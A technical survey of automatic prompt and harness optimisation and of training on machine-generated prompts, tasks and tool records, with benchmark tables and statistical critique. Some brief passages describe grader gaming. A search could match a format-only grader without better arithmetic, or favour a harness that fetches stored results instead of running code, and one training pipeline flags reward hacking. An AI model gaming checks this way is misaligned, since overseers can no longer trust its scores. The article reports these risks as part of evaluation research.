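In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts, but nothing checked whether the new wording produced a closer match. Prompt optimisation, the automatic search for better-scoring prompts, adds that check. Researchers have since extended the search to whole harnesses, including their tools, memory and error handling. Some searches have raised a bare starting prompt's score by 20 points or more. For recent coding agents, the gains have sometimes disappeared on tasks that the search didn't use.

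Let s(M, H, xᵢ) be the score of model M with setup H on task xᵢ. The weights of M stay fixed, and the program looks for the setup with the highest average on a sample of n tasks:

Ĥ = arg max_H [s(M, H, x₁) + … + s(M, H, xₙ)] / n

Each trial run takes time and money, so the number of runs is also limited. The developer wants the setup that will do best on future tasks, and results on the sample are only a guide to that.

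### The search loop

Most methods use some version of this loop:

1. Propose a first prompt, such as "Fix the error in this file."
2. Run the model with that prompt on a batch of training tasks.
3. Score each run, for example by executing the repaired file.
4. Diagnose the failures. A model reads the failed runs and writes down what went wrong, perhaps that the agent finished without running the file.
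5. Revise the prompt to deal with the diagnosis, usually in several versions.
6. Select the version that scores best on a separate validation set, then go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The developer then scores the winner on a test set not used in the search. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used this design on a small scale. It used half of its 100, 200 or 300 examples to find failures and the other half to choose between revised prompts, and it stopped after three rounds.

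### From guessing phrases to reading failures

The first well-known methods had no diagnosis step. Automatic Prompt Engineer (Zhou et al., 2022) gave a model some inputs with their correct outputs, had it generate candidate instructions that might connect them, and kept the candidates that scored best. It also found a longer version of "Let's think step by step" that raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0%.

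OPRO (Yang et al., 2023) gave a language model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asked it for a better one. The most famous prompt it found was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". With it, Google's PaLM 2 scored 80.2% on GSM8K, against 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". The model can see from the scores which prompts worked, but not why the others failed.

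DSPy (Khattab et al., 2023) is a programming framework for tasks that take several model calls. The developer specifies the inputs and outputs of each call, and an optimiser fills in the prompts. The early optimisers ran the program on training tasks and reused successful runs as worked examples. The resulting programs generally beat standard few-shot prompts by over 25% with GPT-3.5 and over 65% with Llama 2 13B. A later optimiser, MIPROv2, searches for instructions and examples together.

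*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that revises prompts based on written diagnoses. GEPA runs a candidate prompt on a small batch of tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler error message. A model reads this record and rewrites the instructions for one step of the program. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and scores it on the validation set.

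GEPA keeps each prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, and picks one to revise with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the top score, counting ties. Suppose prompt A solves eight of ten tasks, and prompt B solves only five, including the two that A fails. A has an 8/13 chance of being picked and B has a 5/13 chance, so the search can still build on what B does right on those two tasks. On four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best overall score.

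#### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt (%) | MIPROv2 (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | Trial runs for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
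| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
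| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average with about a sixth of the trial runs. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompt. The full search used 3,593 runs, and nobody could have known at run 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Counting all runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer than GRPO.

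GEPA is more efficient because it uses more information from each run. GRPO reduces a run to a single number, while GEPA can diagnose one compiler error and derive a general rule from it. GEPA used most of its runs to score candidates on the validation set and needed only 79 to 737 training runs to reach its best prompts. However, GRPO gained just one point on HotpotQA, so a better GRPO training setup might have narrowed the difference.

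The largest gains came where the starting prompt left the most out. In the HotpotQA program, one model call writes a second search query after the first search has found part of the answer. The starting prompt for that call was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It left out that the query should look for documents the first search had missed. GEPA's prompt includes a long explanation of this, with examples. A competent developer would probably have included some of that explanation from the start, so part of the 20-point gain comes from fixing a careless starting prompt. On AIME-2025, where the problem already includes everything the model needs, changing the weights worked better than changing the prompt.

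Prompt search can also find wording that lowers accuracy. When Agrawal and colleagues set GEPA to search for such wording, it found an instruction that reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The instruction still described the task and the answer format correctly, but it added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most responses then ended with the words "final answer" in angle brackets, copied from the format instruction, instead of a number. Users are unlikely to write such a prompt by accident, but the result shows that a newer model can still be very sensitive to irrelevant text.

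### Searching over harness code

A prompt can tell an agent to test its work, but only code can prevent it from finishing without a test. Guo and colleagues write that programs can increasingly search over and optimise harnesses, as they can prompts.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) builds a playbook of lessons from earlier runs and puts it in the model's context. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a model write code. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program to check its moves in text-based games, and feedback from the game was used to correct the program over a few rounds. The final program blocked every illegal move in 145 games, and with it Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 single-player games, Flash wrote a program that played without a model and earned a higher average reward than GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

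*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searched over a harness's whole program. It saved the code, scores and full logs of every harness it tried as files, and gave a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) free access to them. A single evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, compared with about 2,000 tokens of feedback per round for OPRO and 8,000 for GEPA. The agent searched the files with ordinary commands and read only what it needed.

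The agent wrote much better harnesses when it had the full logs. On a set of text classification tasks, the best harness it wrote with full logs scored 56.7% during the search, compared with 41.3% for the best it wrote with only code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs to the code and scores brought no improvement (38.7%). Like compaction, a summary can leave out the detail that explains a failure.

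#### Seven rounds of one search

The published log of a Meta-Harness run on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how such a search proceeds. The run started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built harness that scored 64.4%.

| Round | Change to the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove stray terminal markers, stop endless loops, and add a prompt about cleaning up | 58.9% |
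| 2 | Keep the marker fix and the new prompt, and stop asking the agent to confirm twice that it has finished | 57.8% |
| 3 | Restore the old prompt and keep only the marker and loop fixes | 63.3% |
| 4 | Repair the confirmation step so that checking the work doesn't restart it | Below the start |
| 5 | Soften the cleaning-up prompt and keep the confirmation | Below the start |
| 6 | Wait for slow commands before calling the model again | Below the start |
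| 7 | Describe the computer in the first prompt | Best so far |

After two failures, the agent noticed that both included the new prompt. It concluded that the instruction to clean up had led the model to delete files it still needed. In round 3, it tested this by restoring the old prompt, and most of the loss disappeared. After three more failures, it stopped changing how the harness worked and tried only adding information. The winning change runs one command before the model starts and puts the results in the prompt, including the files present, the installed programming languages and the available memory. It takes about 80 lines of code and saves the two to four turns that agents usually spend finding this out.

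The agent's explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The four percentages match 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes in 90 attempts, so the first two changes lowered the count by five or six and the third lowered it by one. Differences that small could be due to chance, in which case the agent was explaining random variation. The winning idea is still sensible, because a description of the computer gives the model facts it would otherwise have to look up.

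With Claude Opus 4.6, the final harness passed 76.4% of attempts, while Terminus-KIRA had a published score of 74.7%. The difference is about one and a half tasks out of 89. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the score was 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier harness. Lee and colleagues searched for harnesses and scored them on the same 89 tasks, which they describe as standard practice on this benchmark.

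#### Edits that come with predictions

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with a harness that had only one tool, for running commands. In repeated rounds, GPT-5.4 did the tasks, diagnosed the failures and edited the harness. With each edit, the model had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. The next round checked these predictions, and the program reversed edits that had not worked. The editing model could not change the grader or raise its own reasoning budget.

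Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of between six and seven tasks. Codex, a hand-built harness, scored 71.9% with the same model. Lin and colleagues then added each part of the final harness, alone, to the starting one.

| Harness | Score (%) | Change from start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7 | |
| With the new memory only | 75.3 | +5.6 |
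| With the new tools only | 73.0 | +3.3 |
| With the new automatic checks only | 71.9 | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4 | −2.3 |
| All four parts | 77.0 | +7.3 |

The new memory held 12 lessons from earlier runs, and the new tool looked for relevant instructions in files near each command. The prompt contained 79 lines of general advice, much of which depended on the other parts. The separate gains from the three helpful parts sum to 11.1 points, but together they gave 7.3. Several of the parts made the agent check its work, and repeated checks used up its turns on the hardest tasks. On those tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness scored 53.3%.

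The model was much better at predicting which tasks an edit would fix than which it would break. About a third of the tasks it predicted would improve did so, five times the rate for random guesses. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that got worse, about twice the random rate. A developer who lets a model edit a harness therefore needs to rerun the tasks that already worked.

In the main results, GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points with this method, and the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1, the only double-digit gain. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, however, credits the method with double-digit gains on frontier models.

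### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky candidates. Suppose a search compares 40 prompts on 50 validation questions, and the prompts make no difference. With every prompt, the model always gets 30 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10. Its true accuracy is 35/50, or 70%.

Each prompt gets five of the uncertain questions right on average, but some get seven or eight by luck. In an average search, the best of the 40 prompts gets about 8.3 right, so its score is (30 + 8.3)/50, or 76.6%. The prompt has no real effect, so its apparent gain of nearly 7 points is luck, and a second run would score about 70%.

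The size of this bias depends on how much the scores vary by chance and how many candidates compete. If the standard deviation is σ and there are k equally good candidates, the expected excess is at most

σ × √(2 ln k)

In the example, σ is 3.2 points. With 500 questions in the same proportions, σ would be 1 point and the false gain would be about 2 points. Adding candidates increases this bias slowly, so a larger validation set helps more than a shorter search.

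The same effect may have inflated the 7.3-point gain that Agentic Harness Engineering reports, which comes from the best of its ten rounds. If 20 of the 89 tasks had a 50% chance of being solved on each run, and each task ran twice, the highest-scoring of ten equally good harnesses would appear 2.7 points better than it was, on average. That would be a sizeable share of the gain, but this is only an illustration because the true number of uncertain tasks isn't known.

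A prompt can fail on other tasks even when its good results on the validation tasks aren't due to luck. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidates lowered Qwen3 8B's test score on IFBench from 36.9% to 28.2%. The original prompt was also a candidate, so the chosen prompt must have scored at least as well on the validation set.

An average score can hide these losses. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tracked individual questions while GPT-5 optimised prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. In five of nine setups, the number of questions whose outcome changed was at least five times the net change in the score. In one setup, 17 outcomes changed but the total moved by only one question, so the new prompt fixed nine questions and broke eight, or the reverse. Some of these changes would happen on any rerun, but a company would want to know about broken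 cases that its customers rely on.

### Results on new tasks

Scores on tasks outside the search avoid both problems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for harnesses in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They reran Agentic Harness Engineering on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, with 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for the final test. The next table compares their results with the other tests on new tasks. For Meta-Harness, the starting setup is ACE, the best of the harnesses its search began with.

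| Search method and model | New tasks | Before search (%) | After search (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Qwen3 8B | Test questions from six benchmarks | 45.2 | 54.9 | +9.6 |
| GEPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | Test questions from six benchmarks | 53.0 | 65.2 | +12.2 |
| Meta-Harness, GPT-OSS-120B | Test questions from three classification datasets | 40.9 | 48.6 | +7.7 |
| Meta-Harness, GPT-OSS-120B | Nine other classification datasets | 70.2 | 73.1 | +2.9 |
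| Agentic Harness Engineering, GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Verified | 75.2 | 75.6 | +0.4 |
| Rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 Terminal-Bench tasks | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| Rerun, GPT-5.4 | 34 Terminal-Bench tasks | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| Rerun, GPT-5.4 mini | 34 Terminal-Bench tasks | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |

Small models gained a lot on question answering and classification, but recent coding agents gained almost nothing. Meta-Harness's score dropped from search to test, as expected. Its best score during the search was 56.7%, while the chosen harness scored 48.6% on the test questions, though these might also have been harder.

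Most of the 7.7 points that Meta-Harness gained came from LawBench, where the score rose from 29% to 45%. In this dataset, the model has to pick the criminal charge in a case from 215 options. The winning harness lists the possible labels first, shows a relevant example of each one that has already appeared, and puts similar cases with different labels side by side. On a chemistry dataset, where a list of labels doesn't help much with predicting which molecules react, the score fell from 16% to 14%.

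The rerun by Wang and colleagues limited the search more than the original experiment did. They allowed five rounds instead of ten, with one attempt per task in each round, and removed a component that looked up ideas in public coding agents. Ten validation tasks are also very few for choosing a winner, since each is worth 10 points. With 34 test tasks, the experiment can't rule out a true gain of a few points. But the gain was small even on the tasks used for the search. GPT-5.4's score rose from 75.9% to 78.6%, and the average of the three models rose by 2.1 points.

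*Self-Harness* (2026) found the opposite with weaker models. It tested MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5 on three agent benchmarks. Each run started from a minimal harness and kept an edit only if tests showed that it hadn't broken anything. The pass rate on held-out tasks rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, which is hard to attribute to chance if those tasks weren't used to decide which edits to keep. The largest overall gain was 132% of the starting score, so that starting score can't have been above 43%. A bare harness leaves more to fix when the model scores that low than when it already solves 70% of the tasks.

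#### Moving to another model

Prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3 8B also improved GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points it gained from prompts written for it. Most of what GEPA found was therefore about the tasks rather than specific to Qwen.

The harness that Lin and colleagues developed with GPT-5.4 raised the scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 10.1, 6.3 and 5.1 points. Luck in GPT-5.4's individual runs can't explain these gains, but the harness's fit to the tasks could, because the tests used the same 89 tasks as the search. When GPT-5.4 ran at medium or extra-high reasoning effort instead of high, the gain fell from 7.3 points to 2.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to time limits that suited the high setting, and some of the original 7.3 points may also have been luck.

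In the mathematics experiment by Lee and colleagues, automatic search found a program that looks up similar solved problems. This program raised the scores of five models by 4.7 points on average compared with no lookup. The gain over ordinary keyword search was 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the program.

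*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed prompts from several optimisers and found that a prompt that performs best on one benchmark often loses its advantage on another, and that switching models doesn't fix this. In tests by Lin and colleagues, for example, ACE's playbook of lessons from Terminal-Bench lowered GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 75.2% to 74.6% and increased token use by 29%, because the model had to read advice about the wrong kind of task at every call.

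### Search or more attempts

The attempts used in a search could instead be used to retry the tasks themselves. Ten rounds on 89 tasks, with at least two attempts per task in each round, take at least 1,780 attempts, enough to try every task 20 times. Wang and colleagues therefore gave several methods the same number of attempts, five per task, and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

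When the methods had no access to the tests that grade the tasks, the starting harness scored 68.2%. Five independent attempts, from which the model picked the one it judged best, scored 72.3%. Five rounds of harness revision scored 67.4%, slightly below the starting harness. With access to the tests, five attempts with the starting harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for five versions of the harness. Users can't expect to score 82.0%, because they rarely have the hidden tests to pick out the right attempt.

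A developer searches for a harness once and can use the result on every later task, whereas making five attempts takes five times as much compute on every task. Comparing the two at equal budgets leaves out this advantage. GEPA's few thousand runs add little compute if a company then uses the better prompt to answer a million questions. But the search is only worthwhile if it improves results on new tasks, and the rerun on Terminal-Bench did not find such a gain.

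How practical a search is also depends on the model doing it. Lee and colleagues tested about 60 harnesses in only a few hours, but they think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. They tried only one such agent. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well different models do this work by having each improve one general-purpose harness for a fixed model.

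#### Searching during the task

Harness search did much better on long games. Wang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own notes, skills and tools while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. With up to 2,000 moves per game, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% on average, compared with 43.3% when the harness stayed fixed. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. In one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8% to 100%.

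The agents wrote small programs to compare successive images, mark routes and record which moves led where. Notes alone gave Terra 4.8 of its 17.1 extra points, and the rest came from skills and tools. On five other game and simulation tasks, with 12 hours for each, the same approach raised Opus 4.8's average score from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8.

This kind of search produces a harness for one game, so the harness doesn't need to work on other tasks. The process is more like a person learning a game than a developer building a product. The games also suited this search because the agents started with low scores and could see after every move whether they had made progress. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the basic harness was already enough for most of the tasks the models could solve.

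### Where search found little

Several studies of prompts alone, including some with models from 2026, found small gains or none. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried six optimisers on eight models. The largest gain was 7.57 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which overtook two models that had started ahead of it. GEPA raised the average accuracy of six of the eight models, but no optimiser was best for all of them, and some searches found nothing better and returned the original prompt. The study counts a gain as significant if luck had less than a 5% chance of producing it, without adjusting for the number of tests. Across 48 combinations of model and optimiser, luck alone would produce two or three such gains.

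*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that four families of optimisers produced no gain on strong reasoning models across five benchmarks. It proposes comparing every new prompt with the original on the same questions and using the new one only if it performs better. It also advises against prompt search when the model fails because it lacks knowledge.

The gain from automatic search also depends on the starting prompt. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) had models, including GPT-5.4, detect psychological concepts such as gratitude in text. Automatic search improved performance in five of six cases when it started from a weak prompt, though only one improvement was statistically significant. It made performance worse in three cases when it started from the best prompt people had found. A developer who has already written and tested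 a careful prompt should therefore expect much smaller gains than those in the GEPA table.

### What search can recover

Search is best at finding information that the ordinary setup omits and that is the same for every task in the set. Examples include the instructions for HotpotQA's second query, the list of criminal charges and the description of the computer. In each case, the model could use the information as soon as it was provided. Search can also repair faults in the harness, such as a confirmation step that keeps restarting.

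Automatic search can't recover the part of the elicitation gap that differs from user to user, such as whether a traveller wants visa reminders. At best, it could find a prompt that makes the model ask. It also can't supply a fact that isn't in the weights, documents or tools. When a model fails because it can't reason through a problem, updating its weights may help more than rewording its prompt, as it did on AIME-2025.

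Even where search can help, it improves only what the score measures. A search scored by the hash-sign grader that Pushkin and colleagues tried on GSM8K would quickly find the required format. Qwen's score could rise by 80 points with no change in the model's arithmetic. On the original CORE-Bench, a search might have favored a harness that looked for stored results instead of running the code.

Replacing the grader with the model's own judgment is risky too. When Wang and colleagues withheld the tests, five rounds of revision lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, because the model was repairing faults that no test had confirmed. AutoHarness avoided this problem because a game's rules determine whether a move is legal. Much office work has no such rules. To optimise a prompt for writing reports, a company first needs a grading method that its staff would agree with, and developing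 one may take longer than the search.

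## Training on machine-made prompts, tasks and tool use

Prompt search doesn't change the model's weights, so the harness has to send the winning prompt with every request, and the prompt takes up room in the context window. Developers can instead train the model to behave as though the prompt were there, or train it on program-generated tasks, tools and records of tool calls.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

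*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from Anthropic, introduced context distillation for this purpose. Suppose a repair agent does better when its prompt says "run the file before you finish". The steps in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) would train this habit into the model as follows:

1. Gather raw inputs, in this case requests to repair files. A language model can write them if there are too few real ones.
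2. Insert each input into a teacher prompt, which contains the instruction, and record the model's output.
3. Keep the part of the output that the model should learn. To teach short answers, a developer would delete the written reasoning here and keep only the final answer.
4. Insert the same input into a student prompt, which still names the task but leaves out the instruction.
5. Train the model to produce the recorded output from the student prompt.

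Training on the text of the prompt would be simpler, but a model trained on the sentence "run the file before you finish" learns to write similar sentences, when the aim is for it to run the file.

Let c be the helpful prompt, x the request and y the output. Training reduces the divergence between the teacher's probabilities, p_T, and the student's, p_S:

D = Σ_y p_T(y|c, x) × ln[p_T(y|c, x) / p_S(y|x)]

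Suppose the model runs the file 90% of the time with the instruction and 40% of the time without it (these numbers are invented). If whether to run the file is the only choice in the output, D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.55. D reaches zero when the model runs the file 90% of the time without the instruction, so the student also copies the teacher's 10% failure rate.

In this version, the student trains only on outputs the teacher generated, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier text, even when that text is bad. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore had the student generate each output without the prompt. The teacher, which had the prompt, then assigned probabilities to the possible tokens at each step, and training moved the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

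The medical and safety prompts came from an automatic optimiser. For mathematics and the box-pushing game Sokoban, the context contained lessons a model had drawn from its earlier attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Original distillation, no prompt | On-policy distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
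| Qwen2.5 7B, medical questions | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety classification | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

In every row, the trained model without the prompt beat the untrained model with it. It isn't obvious why a student trained to imitate a teacher would outperform it. Training used questions from the same datasets as the test, so the models may also have learned the usual form of the answers. Other abilities declined only slightly. On a separate instruction-following test, the mathematics model's score fell from 81.3% to 80.8%.

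#### Distilling a harness

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, distilled a harness's whole procedure into a model. For the criminal-charge questions in LawBench, the harness had the model draft an answer, looked up five similar cases with the same label and five with different labels, and had the model decide again. During training, the teacher received everything the harness had gathered, while the student received only the question. They used the same method to classify chemical reactions.

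| Qwen3 8B | Criminal charges (score) | Chemical reactions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no harness | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Original model, with harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO), no harness | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| Distilled from the harness, no harness | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| Distilled from the harness, with harness | 68.4 | 83.6 |

Putting the harness back lowered both scores. In the legal case that Zhao and colleagues examined, the retrieved cases mostly involved an obvious but wrong charge, which kept the trained model from completing a comparison it would otherwise have made itself.

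The harness accounts for less of the gain than the first and fourth rows suggest. Training with GRPO on the same labelled questions, without any harness, produced almost all of the gain on chemistry and about half of it on law. Zhao and colleagues also reported each method's best score from repeated tests during training, which favors lucky results for every method.

Late in training, the legal model also cited a specific past case in 97.5% of a sample of its explanations, although the prompt contained none. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learned the form of the harness's reasoning but not the contents of its case store. The cited cases could therefore be invented, even when the charge is right.

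Distillation can't replace live access to anything outside the model. A repair model can learn to run primes.py without a reminder, but it still needs a tool to run the file.

### Self-Instruct and Toolformer

Context distillation starts from an existing prompt, whereas Self-Instruct (Wang et al., 2022) had a model write the instructions too. Self-Instruct started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. The program repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, asked for more, and discarded any worded too much like an existing one. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the rest.

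This method produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 examples. Training GPT-3 on them raised its score by 33 points on a benchmark of unfamiliar instructions. When the researchers checked 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part. Such noisy data could still teach GPT-3 to carry out an instruction instead of continuing it as text, but it would teach facts or arithmetic poorly.

Later projects often sampled the answers from a model that already followed instructions well. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), which trained on such data from versions of GPT-3, notes that this procedure can be considered a form of context distillation.

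Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) generated tool calls. The open model GPT-J suggested places in ordinary text where a call to a calculator, a search engine or another tool might help, and a program ran the calls. Let L(z) be the model's loss on the text that follows when z comes before it, so a lower L means that the model finds the text easier to predict. Toolformer kept a call only if

min[L(no call), L(call without its result)] − L(call with its result) ≥ τ

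where τ is a fixed threshold. Take the sentence "17 boxes of 24 pens hold 408 pens", and suppose that only the number 408 counts toward the loss. With invented probabilities, the model might give 408 a probability of 0.05 with no call, 0.04 with the call "17 × 24" but no result, and 0.90 with the result. The losses are 3.00, 3.22 and 0.11, so the call reduces the loss by 2.89 and passes a threshold of 1. Including the call without its result in the comparison ensures that the answer is what helps, and not the extra text.

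After GPT-J was trained on the surviving calls, its accuracy on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic problems, rose from 7.5% to 40.4%. With the calculator switched off, the trained model scored 14.8%. Most of the gain therefore depended on having the calculator at run time, and training had taught the model when to call it.

The filtering rule needs no human labels, but it works only where existing text already contains the result of a useful call. Ordinary web pages, for example, don't record the fifty commands someone might type to repair a program.

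### Tasks that a program can check

Newer pipelines generate whole tasks for agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes each task as a problem, an environment to work in, and a system for verifying the result. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's version of GRPO has the model attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's reward, Rᵢ, with the average of its group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

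If all G attempts at a task succeed or all fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. For a pass-or-fail task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this is 99% when p is 50%, but only about 8% when p is 1% or 99%. A useful generator therefore has to produce tasks that the current model solves only some of the time, along with a check that detects success.

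#### Breaking code that works

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made repair tasks by adding bugs to working Python projects. They asked a language model to insert bugs, rewrite functions from their descriptions, and undo past improvements. They also used a program to make random changes, such as deleting a loop, and combined several bugs into one. They kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail. Half of the candidates did, leaving 50,137 tasks from 128 projects.

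Generating the tasks cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, which could have cost up to about $36,000 under the limit of $2 per attempt. The researchers kept records of 5,016 successful attempts and trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%.

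With equal numbers of training records, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.2% when the bugs were made by undoing improvements, 8.8% when they were made by rewriting functions and 8.6% when they were made by random changes. The differences between these three scores are within the margin of error. The model scored only 5.7% when another model had inserted the bugs on request. Machine-written bug reports worked about as well as the original ones (7.7% and 7.8%).

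Showing the failing test in the bug report made the tasks easier for Claude but taught the student model to often skip reproducing the bug. In 500 later repairs, that student tried to reproduce the bug only 127 times, compared with 379 for the student trained on machine-written reports. Real users rarely supply the test, so reproducing the bug is usually necessary.

#### Generated tools

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, generated many of the tools as well. *How Kimi K2 Became One of the Best Tool-Using Models* (2025) reports that the company collected more than 3,000 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and added synthetic ones. *kimi K2*, a summary of the model and its training, reports more than 20,000 tool descriptions. Moonshot then generated agents with different sets of tools, tasks with written grading criteria,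 and simulated conversations. It ran coding tasks in real environments with tests.

According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model also learned from scores it gave its own outputs where no strict check was available. Its benchmark results also reflect pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens, so they can't isolate the effect of the generated tool data.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) has better evidence on this point. Its agent training used about 85,000 tasks, most of them in the three groups below. The remaining 5,908 were problems in mathematics, logic and data science that required running code.

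| Type of task | Number | Environment | Condition for keeping a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | A checking agent confirms the reference answer, and every answer from a group of other agents is wrong |
| Code repair | 24,667 | Real projects | The known fix makes failing tests pass and breaks none |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 1,827 generated environments | The generator's own solution passes its check, and the model succeeds at least once in 100 tries |

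One generated task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The limit on other spending depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a valid plan requires searching through many combinations, but a short Python function can check a finished plan. To build such a task, an agent collects data on hotels and restaurants, writes tools for looking them up, and starts with a simple request. It then makes the request harder in stages, updating the solution and the check each time. The solution can access the data only through these tools.

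On a sample of 50 general tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and GPT-5 in 62%, so the tasks weren't trivial for models of that date. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to a version of V3.2 using only these synthetic tasks, and its scores rose substantially on the tool-use benchmarks τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. A model whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code showed no such improvement. The general tasks made up about 5% of the full set, so their variety seems to have mattered more than their number for this kind of work.

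#### Generated harnesses

*Nex-N1* (2025) also generated harnesses, using a system that turned written descriptions into more than 200 harnesses and environments. Some had a single agent, and others had a network of up to 34 agents and helpers. The training records covered seven formats for tool calls. Another agent read the records in batches and flagged faults such as repetition, invented facts and reward hacking (getting a good grade without doing the task). The table shows scores before and after training.

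| Starting model | τ²-bench (customer service) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | BaxBench (server programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.8 → 80.2 | 66.0 → 70.6 | 22.2 → 31.8 | 50.1 → 59.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.5 → 72.1 | 12.9 → 50.5 | 7.9 → 16.7 | 35.6 → 34.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 28.5 → 65.3 | 9.6 → 29.7 | 6.0 → 8.3 | 27.2 → 13.6 |

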